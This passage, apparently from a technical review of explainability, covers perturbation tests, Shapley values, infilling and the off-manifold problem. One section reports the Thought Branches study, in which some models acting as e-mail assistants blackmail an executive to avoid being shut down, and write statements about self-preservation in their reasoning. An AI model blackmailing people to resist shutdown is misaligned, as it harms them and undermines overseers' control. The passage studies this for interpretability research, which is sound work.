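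The question of whether the infiller should see the sentence about Monday is part of a wider dispute that began among researchers who calculate Shapley values. Calculating a Shapley value requires the model's output when only some features (separate items of input) are known, so the unknown ones need substitute values. The conditional expectation averages the output over values that fit the known features, while the marginal expectation averages it over values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features.

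Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal expectation with a small example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data the inputs are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output, and the explanation has to divide that 0.5 between the inputs.

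Under the conditional expectation, learning x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must equal x₂. Learning x₂ after x₁ does not change the expected output. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so x₂ receives 0.25 although the model never uses it. Under the marginal expectation, learning x₂ reveals nothing about x₁, so x₂ receives 0.

The outcome is different, and in one respect worse, when an investigator removes a single input and keeps the other, as in leave-one-out testing.

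| Method | Credit for x₁ (used) | Credit for x₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 0.50 | 0 |
| Removing one input, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input, marginal | 0.50 | 0 |

When only one input is removed, the unused input correctly gets no credit under either rule. But under the conditional rule, the input that determines the output also gets no credit, because x₂ always reveals what x₁ was. This is an extreme case of the leak in the clinical note. An infiller that reads the whole context can hide real influence in a leave-one-out test. Methods that remove many combinations of spans can also credit a span the model ignores.

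Janzing and colleagues use a causal argument to support the marginal expectation. They treat the numbers fed into a program as the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world. To learn what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they would have been, which gives the marginal expectation. Their experiments add less than this argument because they used linear models and took the correct credit for each feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what the marginal method gives for a linear model by definition.

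The objection to the marginal method is that it must evaluate the model on cases such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes the procedure as splicing data points together and argues that it is justified only if the features are independent. The paper develops two ways to keep the inputs realistic. One is to train a generative model to fill in the unknown features.

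In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both sides are right for different purposes. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In an experiment with a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values. These values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses.

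A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any one model than about the genes themselves. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values were true to the data in the sense that they found more of the 40 genes, because they also gave credit to genes the model did not use. Training a different linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes worked about as well and took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

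Credit for an unused feature can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional method gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. If the excluded feature were race, such credit could reveal that the model was using a substitute for it.

The loan case is the better guide for finding out what a particular model relied on, and Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI systems. That advice is harder to follow with text. A linear model gives a sensible output for any combination of inputs, but a language model might react to a note that reports both a normal temperature and a fever in ways unrelated to either fact. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which assigns credit according to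 why the features are correlated. For a linear model, it gives the marginal result when a common cause produces the correlation and the conditional result when two features influence each other. This option requires causal knowledge that an investigator may not have. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of method a source of controversy.

### LIME-LLM

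Large language models can infill whole phrases and follow instructions about what the replacement should do. LLiMe (2025) uses this ability to replace LIME's random deletions with fluent paraphrases. Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes syntax, tone and vocabulary at the same time, so nobody can tell which change affected the classifier's output.

Their own method, LIME-LLM, fixes in advance which words each sample keeps and which it masks. The infiller writes one text for each of these lists and must copy the kept words exactly. Half of the 20 samples are neutral infills, where the infiller chooses words to preserve the classifier's original label. The other half are boundary infills, which aim for a different label. In the review "The film was terrible", a neutral infill might change "film" to "movie", and a boundary infill might change "terrible" to "wonderful".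 For boundary infills the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, so "poor" could not replace "terrible". As in LIME, a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then scores each word.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. The table gives the AUROC of each method's scores for identifying the words that people had marked as the reasons for the label.

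| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. The largest gains are due largely to LIME's strangely low scores. They attribute its 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences to the lack of any signal in broken text, but a method without signal should score about 0.5. LIME consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would have given a score of 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's, and reversing it for the hateful posts would have given 0.664. Until someone explains this pattern, LIME is a poor baseline. LLiMe is little better for the hateful posts. It failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of them,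 probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

The comparison with Integrated Gradients is fairer, but its outcome depends on the infiller. The results in the table use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM scored 0.578, 0.550 and 0.578, below Integrated Gradients on the first two datasets.

A bigger problem is that the test measures agreement with people, although Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the explanations are more faithful. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on the word "Posting". An explanation that correctly named this word would have scored badly, because no person would have marked it as a reason to label a post atheist.

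The infiller is also given a target label, which pushes the scores towards human judgment. Asked to make a review positive, it will change the words that people consider decisive, and the masks for boundary infills already favour such words. The linear model is then fitted to samples in which the label flips when "terrible" is missing and stays the same when "film" is missing, but in the second case the infiller was instructed to keep the label. Even if the classifier reacted strongly to "film", these samples might never show it. The classifier did change its answer in the flipped samples, but the scores cannot establish whether the infiller could have had as much effect by changing other words.

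Mihaila and colleagues strengthened this tendency by refining their instructions on examples in which, for two of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the marked words. The main text says that two people labelled the test texts independently, but an appendix describes people checking words that a language model had marked. If the appendix is right, some of the agreement may be between one language model and another.

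A fairer test would leave the labels out of the instructions, choose the masks at random, and use a classifier built to depend on some innocuous word. The correct explanation would then be known, and it would differ from the one people expect.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

When testing a model's own chain of thought, the best source of replacement text is the model itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point, and off-policy if not. Sentences written by hand or copied from another chain of thought are off-policy.

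Macar and colleagues compared the two in a scenario from earlier safety research. The model acts as a company's e-mail assistant and learns that an executive, who is having an affair, plans to shut it down that afternoon. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

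Off-policy sentences had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail. Resampled ones had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated blackmail altogether. This may be because the model ignored handwritten sentences more often. In the blackmail scenario, it carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of resampled ones. In a related scenario about whistleblowing, the figures were 14.0% and 7.1%.

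Unnatural text can therefore either exaggerate or understate influence. A padding token made a comma look important, whereas an out-of-place sentence, which the model ignored, made doubt look unimportant. Sentences taken from the same model's other chains of thought had the right style but did no better than handwritten ones, so fit with the surrounding reasoning seems to matter more than style. Macar and colleagues matched the resampled sentences by approximate meaning, so those sentences may instead have had a larger effect because they were stronger or more specific. A larger effect is also not necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the true effect of doubt in these cases.

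Resampling has its own version of the leak. If an investigator removes "My primary goal is survival" and lets the model continue, the model may write the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues deal with this as follows:

1. Resample the reasoning from the target sentence onwards.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is too similar, resample again from there.
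4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, and count the rounds.

They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They measure the sentence's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original distribution of actions and the distribution in the runs where the idea has disappeared entirely. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence only once, all kinds of sentence appeared about equally important. When they also kept the idea from returning, sentences that formed a plan appeared more important than the rest. Statements about self-preservation disappeared within about one to four rounds of replacement and had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are mostly rationalisations. They do not claim to have shown that self-preservation plays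 no part, since a model may have a motive that it does not write down.

The method depends on reliably judging whether two sentences share an idea. Macar and colleagues use a BERT-based measure of similarity, which may overlook a negation, so a later remark that rejects survival as a goal might count as a repetition. The method also takes a lot of computation, since they drew 100 continuations for each sentence. They consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it works.

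### Real neighbours as counterfactuals

An investigator can avoid generating text by finding a real case that differs slightly from the original. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with seven tabular datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They used a template to turn each record into a short description and paired it with other records that differed in at most two features. They then tested 18 models on the resulting 7,000 pairs.

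They had several complaints about synthetic edits. Random insertions and unrestricted rewriting by language models can drift away from natural data. One earlier method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer cases. Edits to a single concept cannot show how concepts interact, and a counterfactual too distant from the original tests the model's other world knowledge.

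The purpose of the pairs was to test self-explanations. A second model, the predictor, saw the first model's answer about one patient and guessed its answer about the neighbouring patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

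If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Averaged over five predictors, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information. But for the models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. It chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

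These results concern how well an explanation predicts behaviour. Real neighbours are useful for testing a target span because their facts fit together, although the template still determines the wording. But if a neighbour differs in two features, a changed answer does not show which one caused the change. Close neighbours are also almost unknown among long documents, though they are common in a table with a dozen categories.

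Real data also keep the correlations that cause leaks. An investigator who searched hospital records for patients with a five-day cough and a fever that began on Monday would find few with a normal temperature. If the neighbour may differ in two ways, the investigator can choose a patient with neither a high reading nor a fever since Monday. Such a patient is realistic, but the comparison measures the effect of the fever as a whole, as deleting both sentences does, and does not show which sentence the model used.

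## The off-manifold problem

The off-manifold problem is the concern that a model's answers to texts nobody would have written reveal little about how it used the evidence. Using real cases avoids such texts, but most perturbation tests have to query the model on them.

### What the terms mean for text

A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, inside a larger space. The term suits data because realistic cases usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* makes this precise for numerical data. If d hidden factors produce n features, and d is smaller than n, then real cases can vary in only d directions and satisfy n − d constraints:

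Ψₖ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 for k = 1, …, n − d

An input that breaks a constraint is off the manifold. In the earlier example with two inputs that are always equal, the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 breaks it. In the clinical note, the woman's fever is a hidden factor behind both the temperature reading and the sentence about Monday, so changing only the reading to 37.0 °C breaks the link between them.

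Nobody can write down such constraints for language, and it is doubtful that texts form a manifold at all. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the token embeddings of four open models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On a smooth manifold, the number of tokens within a small distance r of a given token should grow as a fixed power of r. They found many tokens where the power changed abruptly as r increased. They examined single tokens, not whole texts, but their result is a good reason to treat the manifold of texts as a metaphor for the range of texts that occur naturally.

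Whether a text is out-of-distribution depends on the model. Hase and colleagues define an out-of-distribution text as one not drawn from the data distribution used to train the model, or to fine-tune it if it was fine-tuned. A sentence containing BERT's mask token is off-manifold, since people do not write that way, but it was in-distribution during BERT's original training. An ordinary French film review is on the manifold but out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on English clinical notes. Strictly, the definition depends on how a text was produced, so a clinical note with words deleted is out-of-distribution even if a doctor might have written the same note. In practice, researchers call a text out-of-distribution if training would rarely have included anything like it.

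### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An altered text may be ungrammatical, incoherent (the meanings of its parts do not fit together), improbable according to a language model, or absent from the training data. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

| Property | Example | Why it lacks the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical | "I should of known." | The meaning is clear and the mistake is common online |
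| Incoherent | "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." | The grammar is correct, and so many people have quoted the sentence that models have probably learned it |
| Improbable | "The moons emerge", in an astronomy text the model read once | The sentence is correct and makes sense, but people seldom write about several moons |
| Absent from the training data | A new clinical note | Its wording and content are ordinary, but nobody had written it before |

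The second and third examples come from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains a sentence's probability by how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it correctly. An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

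When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, no score based on probability separated them with an AUROC above 0.75. Comparing the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence worked better. Both models tested, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, gave a higher probability to the grammatical version about 80% of the time. A low probability is therefore weak evidence that an alteration has broken the grammar, unless it is compared with the probability of the original.

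The off-manifold problem arises when the training data included nothing similar enough to a text to shape the model's response to it. The absence of the exact text is harmless, as the new clinical note shows, and models routinely give sensible answers about texts that were not in their training data. Nobody has a sharp criterion for "similar enough". Broken grammar, incoherence and low probability are only clues that a text may be unfamiliar in this way.

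### The argument from confounding

The case against unnatural inputs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The altered text lies outside the model's training distribution.
2. Training does not settle how the model responds there.
3. The measured change therefore mixes the effect of the lost evidence with an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar text.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the alteration. It is doubtful when an investigator deletes one of five retrieved passages, but quite likely true when the investigator replaces a sentence with a row of dots.

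A small example supports the second premise. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data, and that three models output x₁, x₂ and x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂). The models agree on every real case, so such data cannot distinguish them, however much of it there is. On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, they output 1, 0 and 101. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* generalises this to any constraint that equals zero on real data. Adding the constraint to any of a model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its outputs on real cases.

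A model's behavior is not necessarily random where the training data doesn't settle it. Feng and colleagues compared two different models and found that they mostly agreed about sentence fragments, apparently because both had learned something from complete sentences that carried over to fragments.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued that if a model does worse after an investigator removes part of its input, one cannot tell whether the cause is the missing information or the shift in distribution. Later researchers cite this version of the conclusion. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem with photographs, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each with the average colour.

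| Training and test photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on intact photographs | 76.68 |
| Trained on intact photographs, tested on altered ones | 0.5 |
| Trained and tested on altered photographs | 63.53 |

The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to recognise most of the objects, so most of the drop to 0.5% must have come from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs. This is strong evidence that the confounding can be very large, but not that it is large when one sentence is removed from a page of text.

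In the same terms, the score drop for a text has two parts. Let p* be the probability given by a model whose training also covered texts altered in this way:

p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′) = [p(ŷ | x) − p*(ŷ | x′)] + [p*(ŷ | x′) − p(ŷ | x′)]

Redacting the temperature in the clinical note lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.62. If a model trained on redacted notes would have given 0.70, then 0.10 of the drop comes from the missing reading and 0.08 from the unfamiliar marker.

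An unnatural input can spoil an explanation even when the model responds to it correctly. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes an experiment in which the right explanation was known. Each artificial record had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in the outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. Shapley values calculated from spliced records, which mixed features from different records, should have given those five features the highest scores. They failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when it had the most. The splicing had created new outliers, which the model correctly detected, so its responses reflected the splicing rather than the record being explained.

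### The reply that nothing is ambiguous

Hase and colleagues reject the argument as Hooker and colleagues state it. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what caused the drop in confidence. A model trained on such inputs might have answered differently, but it would be a different model. In the formula above, p* describes that other model, so splitting the drop in two compares two models and does not uncover two causes inside one.

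One of Hooker and colleagues' own demonstrations fits this reply better than it fits their argument. They generated data with 16 features that all contained the same strong noise, and only four also contained a faint trace of the correct label. They then replaced the features with a constant in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those 12 features had been important. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues count the first result as an error, but the model was a least-squares fit, which would use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The test without retraining therefore gave a fair picture of what the model relied on, though it was misleading about which features contained information about the label.

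Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining has a matching weakness, because the model they test is no longer the one that needed explaining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that rankings of explanation methods based on their procedure are biased towards blurriness. That criticism does not affect the comparison above, in which the pixels were chosen at random.

### Social misalignment

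Hase and colleagues still object to out-of-distribution inputs, for another reason. They call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. They suggest that people who hear that a word was important expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. People do not expect the importance score to depend on the random seed, which determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training data, or on the model prior, the tendencies that come from the model's design rather than from data. Both can strongly influence the score on unfamiliar inputs, because the model had no data from which to learn a response.

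Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. An investigator explains each classification by replacing the word with the mask token, so every altered input is the same single mask token. That input never appeared in the sentiment training, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for it.

For example, suppose two such models differ only in their random seed. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "decent" 0.80, but one gives the lone mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20.

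| Word | Importance if the mask token gets 0.90 | Importance if it gets 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| decent | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The models make the same prediction for every word in the dictionary, but "decent" appears to count against a positive label in the first model and to be strong evidence for one in the second. The seed affects only the level of the scores here, so comparisons between words with the same predicted label are unaffected. For example, "superb" scores 0.15 more than "decent" in both models.

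The example is extreme because none of the original input remains. In a long document with one redacted sentence, the rest of the text still guides the answer. BERT's original training also included the mask token, which may constrain its answer somewhat. Hase and colleagues note that seeds affect answers to ordinary inputs as well, so the misalignment is a matter of degree. They propose including altered inputs in training so that the model learns from data how to respond to them.

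Their two arguments are compatible. The first is about what caused the answer to change, and the second is about what a reader will conclude from the change. Both apply to the claim that the model had relied on the reading, because that claim is about how the model handled the original note. Neither applies to the weaker claim that "yes" became less likely when a marker hid the reading.

A faithful explanation of one particular model should include the seed's effects on its answer to the original text, because the seed helped make the model what it is. But in the dictionary example, the seed had no effect on those answers. It changed only the answer to an input that no user would submit.

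### Models that differ only on unrealistic inputs

If real data don't determine how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, someone can choose that behaviour deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a discriminatory model can appear fair when explanation methods test it on such inputs.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* reports a similar result for two models that predicted people's incomes from census records and made the same prediction for 98.5% of them. Shapley values computed from spliced records gave a person's sex no importance in one model, while values computed from realistic records were similar for both models.

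The zero may be literally correct, since a model can stop using the entry for sex and infer the same information from other entries. But it would still mislead someone who wanted to know whether men and women with otherwise similar records received different predictions. These results show that a biased model can have a reassuring explanation, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because in each case someone deliberately created the discrepancy.

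Keeping every input realistic can give credit to features that the model never uses. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise in which features are set to chosen values, as in the marginal method, but the model is evaluated only on inputs that stay on the manifold. Applying this to text would require a way to tell which inputs are on the manifold.

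### Whether current models have outgrown the problem

Most of these arguments date from when researchers studied small classifiers. Current language models learn from enormous collections of text, which presumably include misspelled posts, truncated web pages, forms full of "N/A" and redacted official documents. If so, many altered texts are no longer out-of-distribution, and the first premise fails.

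The objection has some force for general chat models but much less for fine-tuned ones. For example, the fine-tuning data for the model that predicted receptor binding had no placeholders in filenames, whatever its earlier training data contained. The objection is also weaker for some alterations than others. The handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted into a model's reasoning were good English and unusual only in that place, yet the model ignored them more often than sentences it had generated itself.

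Training a model on redacted documents also solves only part of the problem. After reading thousands of them, the model has learned a response to [REDACTED], so the response no longer depends mainly on the seed. But the measured change still combines the effect of removing the reading with the effect of whatever the model has learned that a redaction marker implies.

The FLUKE tests are relevant to the objection because Otmakhova and colleagues conclude from them that, in general, fluent edits disturb models more than corrupted text does. The table averages the instability scores over the six tasks, giving each task equal weight. The middle column covers all the models tested, which on four of the tasks include older ones such as BERT.

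| Edit | All models (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 4 | 4 |
| Changed punctuation | 4 | 4 |
| Changed capitalisation | 6 | 4 |
| An extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 5 | 5 |
| Synonyms and similar replacements | 6 | 6 |
| Casual style | 9 | 7 |
| Singaporean English | 10 | 5 |
| Active voice changed to passive | 10 | 6 |

Spelling errors do little harm, which supports the objection. But the contrast with fluent edits is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Adding a word or using a synonym was about as disruptive as changing capital letters. The edits with the highest scores in the middle column also tend to change more of the sentence, which may explain part of the gap. The passive voice figure comes largely from one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, where instability reached 26%. For GPT-5, all the differences are small.

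Two tasks were exceptions to the general pattern. Capital letters help a model in the task of finding names, and in the instruction-following task models sometimes treated the capitalisation of an instruction as part of what they had to do. Capitalisation carried information in both tasks, so changing it did more than add noise.

FLUKE's corrupted texts contain small everyday errors, not missing words, redaction markers or rows of dots, so it cannot show whether models tolerate the alterations used to test evidence. It does show that a naturally worded edit is not necessarily neutral, so an investigator who replaces a sentence with fluent text can still change the model's answer through the new text's style or grammar.

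*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the explanation for a model's answer, rather than the answer itself, changes when the text is altered. It compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which read the whole text in both directions at once, with four decoders from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which read from left to right and predict the next token. For each text, the researchers used leave-one-out deletion to find the most important word, then altered the text and repeated the search. The table gives the share of cases in which the top word changed, out of 64,800 in total.

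| Alteration | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| All alterations together | 0.470 | 0.125 |
| Deleting random words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

The gap remained among cases in which the model's label stayed the same. Larger decoders were also more stable, with a rate of 0.083 for Llama 70B and about 0.149 for the two smallest. This appears to support the use of perturbation tests on modern models, because deletion still identifies the same word even in a damaged text.

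Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their decoders had at least 56 times as many parameters as their encoders, so the difference may be due to size rather than architecture. A stable explanation can also be consistently misleading.

Their method of breaking ties raises a further doubt, because they took the leftmost word when several tied for the top. If a model is so confident that no single deletion changes its recorded probability, every word ties at zero and the first word is always chosen. The explanation then looks perfectly stable but contains no information. Restricting the count to unchanged labels would not remove such cases, and measuring the overlap between the top five words, as they also did, might not either. Their formula also compares the positions of the top words. Applied literally, it would count a change whenever deleting an earlier word shifted the top word's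 position, which could inflate the high rate for encoders under deletion.

Even if this experiment had no flaws, it would not test the argument from misalignment, because it compares altered texts within one model rather than models trained with different seeds. The dictionary classifier always gives the same answer for a lone mask token, but the same classifier trained with another seed might give a different answer.

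## Measuring the disturbance and adapting the model

Hase and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with unnatural inputs. They looked for the alteration that disturbs the model least, and they adapted the model so that altered texts would be familiar to it.

### Five replacement functions compared

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each test text and measured how far accuracy fell with each of five replacement functions. They used accuracy as a proxy for how far out of distribution the altered texts were.

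| Replacement function | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The rest of the network cannot read it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | It disappears and the gap closes | Up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token (BERT, film reviews) |
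| Marginalization | A language model fills the gap several times, and the answers are averaged | Regularly more than 10 points worse than the best |

Hase and colleagues recommend hiding text with the attention mask or the mask token when a model has had no special training. That advice suits BERT and similar models but is hard to follow with most chat models.

Marginalization's poor result may be largely due to the procedure. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues made ten random removals per text and took a majority vote of the answers. Marginalization was more than ten times slower, so they used one removal and no vote. When each removal hides 80% of the tokens, about 89% of all tokens (1 − 0.8¹⁰) are visible in at least one of ten versions. The vote therefore drew on most of the text, while marginalization used only a fifth of it. If single answers to a two-way question were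 right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a vote of ten would be right about 90% of the time. One model's errors on the same text are not independent, so the real benefit was smaller, but voting could still explain part of the gap.

### What accuracy can show

Infilling would score poorly on this measure even under an equal procedure, because it can add false evidence. Suppose the infiller replaces "dreadful" with "delightful" in a negative review. The new text is natural and the model correctly classifies it as positive, but this counts as an error because the label is still that of the original review. At 80% removal, the infiller writes most of the review. Low accuracy under infilling is therefore poor evidence that the texts were out of distribution.

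The other four functions add no such words, but the missing information alone lowers accuracy. As with the score drop, disturbance is only the part of this fall that a model trained on texts altered in the same way would avoid. Accuracy also doesn't capture disturbance that leaves the chosen answer unchanged, as happened with the redacted temperature in the clinical note.

### Counterfactual Training

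Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to include altered texts in training, which they call Counterfactual Training. For a classifier of clinical notes it would work like this:

1. Take a batch of training notes with their correct answers.
2. For each note, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
3. Pick the tokens to keep at random, and remove the rest with the replacement function that later tests will use.
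4. Add the altered notes to the batch, each with its original answer.
5. Train on the doubled batch in the usual way.

Each training text keeps its original answer even when the decisive words are gone. The model cannot recover the answer from a nearly empty note, so it reduces its error most by matching each answer's probability to how often that answer accompanies the remaining words. It therefore learns how to respond to gaps mainly from data, as the argument from social misalignment requires. Words are removed at random because running an explanation method on every training text would take far too long.

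Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the largest loss was 1.46 points. BERT's accuracy on altered SNLI texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

The differences between replacement functions also nearly vanished. Hase and colleagues report one exception, a gap of 2.23 points between the attention mask and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were missing. The small differences support their use of accuracy as a measure for functions that add no words. If the zero vector had destroyed much more information than the attention mask, training could not have restored it, so most of its deficit on SNLI must have come from unfamiliarity. They left out marginalization because it was too slow, so the experiment doesn't test accuracy as a measure for the function where it is most doubtful.

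Counterfactual Training also changed the explanation scores. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points; lower is better. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best. Anchors looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

| Explanation method | Standard model | After Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
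| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

Anchors beats LIME on the standard models but loses to it on the adapted ones, so the choice of model can reverse which method appears to explain better. The negative score for random search means the standard models were more confident when given only a few selected words than when given the full text, much as in the input reduction experiments. Comprehensiveness under random search fell on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points.

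Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar texts easily push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, so a search soon finds words whose removal looks decisive. They warn that better-scoring explanations are not a reason to prefer standard models. But part of the change may be real, because a model trained to answer from fragments of text may learn to rely on more words, each of which would then matter less.

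### Retraining after removal and separate evaluators

Counterfactual Training adapts a model once. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the method behind Hooker and colleagues' photograph experiments, trains new models for every explanation method under test:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
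3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test photographs, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

Removing the features that a good ranking places first should reduce accuracy faster than removing features at random. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did no better than random. Only two methods that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat it. Redundancy can hide importance here too, which is one reason to test several levels of removal. ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so an investigator cannot use it to check whether one explanation of one clinical note is right.

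Retraining also creates a problem because the new model can learn from which text was removed. Suppose a method marks the temperature sentence whenever the answer is "yes" and the cough sentence whenever it is "no". A model retrained on notes with the marked sentences removed can predict the answer from which sentence is missing.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of such a code. It examines L2X, which jointly trains one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. When L2X could keep only one pixel of each handwritten digit, it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The selecting network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

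Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator q on random selections:

maximise the average of log q(correct answer | x with a random half of its features hidden)

A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature. The tosses don't depend on the input, so the evaluator cannot learn to infer the answer from which features are missing. On the single pixels selected by L2X, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

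Coin tosses decided which of each image's 784 pixels to keep, so the evaluator's training images nearly always showed about 392 pixels and practically never just one. L2X's one-pixel selections were therefore out of distribution for the evaluator too. The verdict on L2X is surely right, since one pixel cannot identify a digit, but an evaluator trained this way might underrate a single decisive sentence in a long document. Counterfactual Training reduces that risk by varying the share of tokens it keeps.

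EVAL-X also differs from a perturbation test because it estimates what the selected words reveal about the correct answer. Hase and colleagues object that this may not reflect what the original model used. EVAL-X will still give an informative sentence a high score if the classifier ignores it.

### Missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the skew in a model's predictions caused by how an investigator hides parts of the input. When the researchers blacked out half of each photograph, a standard image network's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These labels reasonably describe a picture covered in black squares, but they have little to do with what remained visible.

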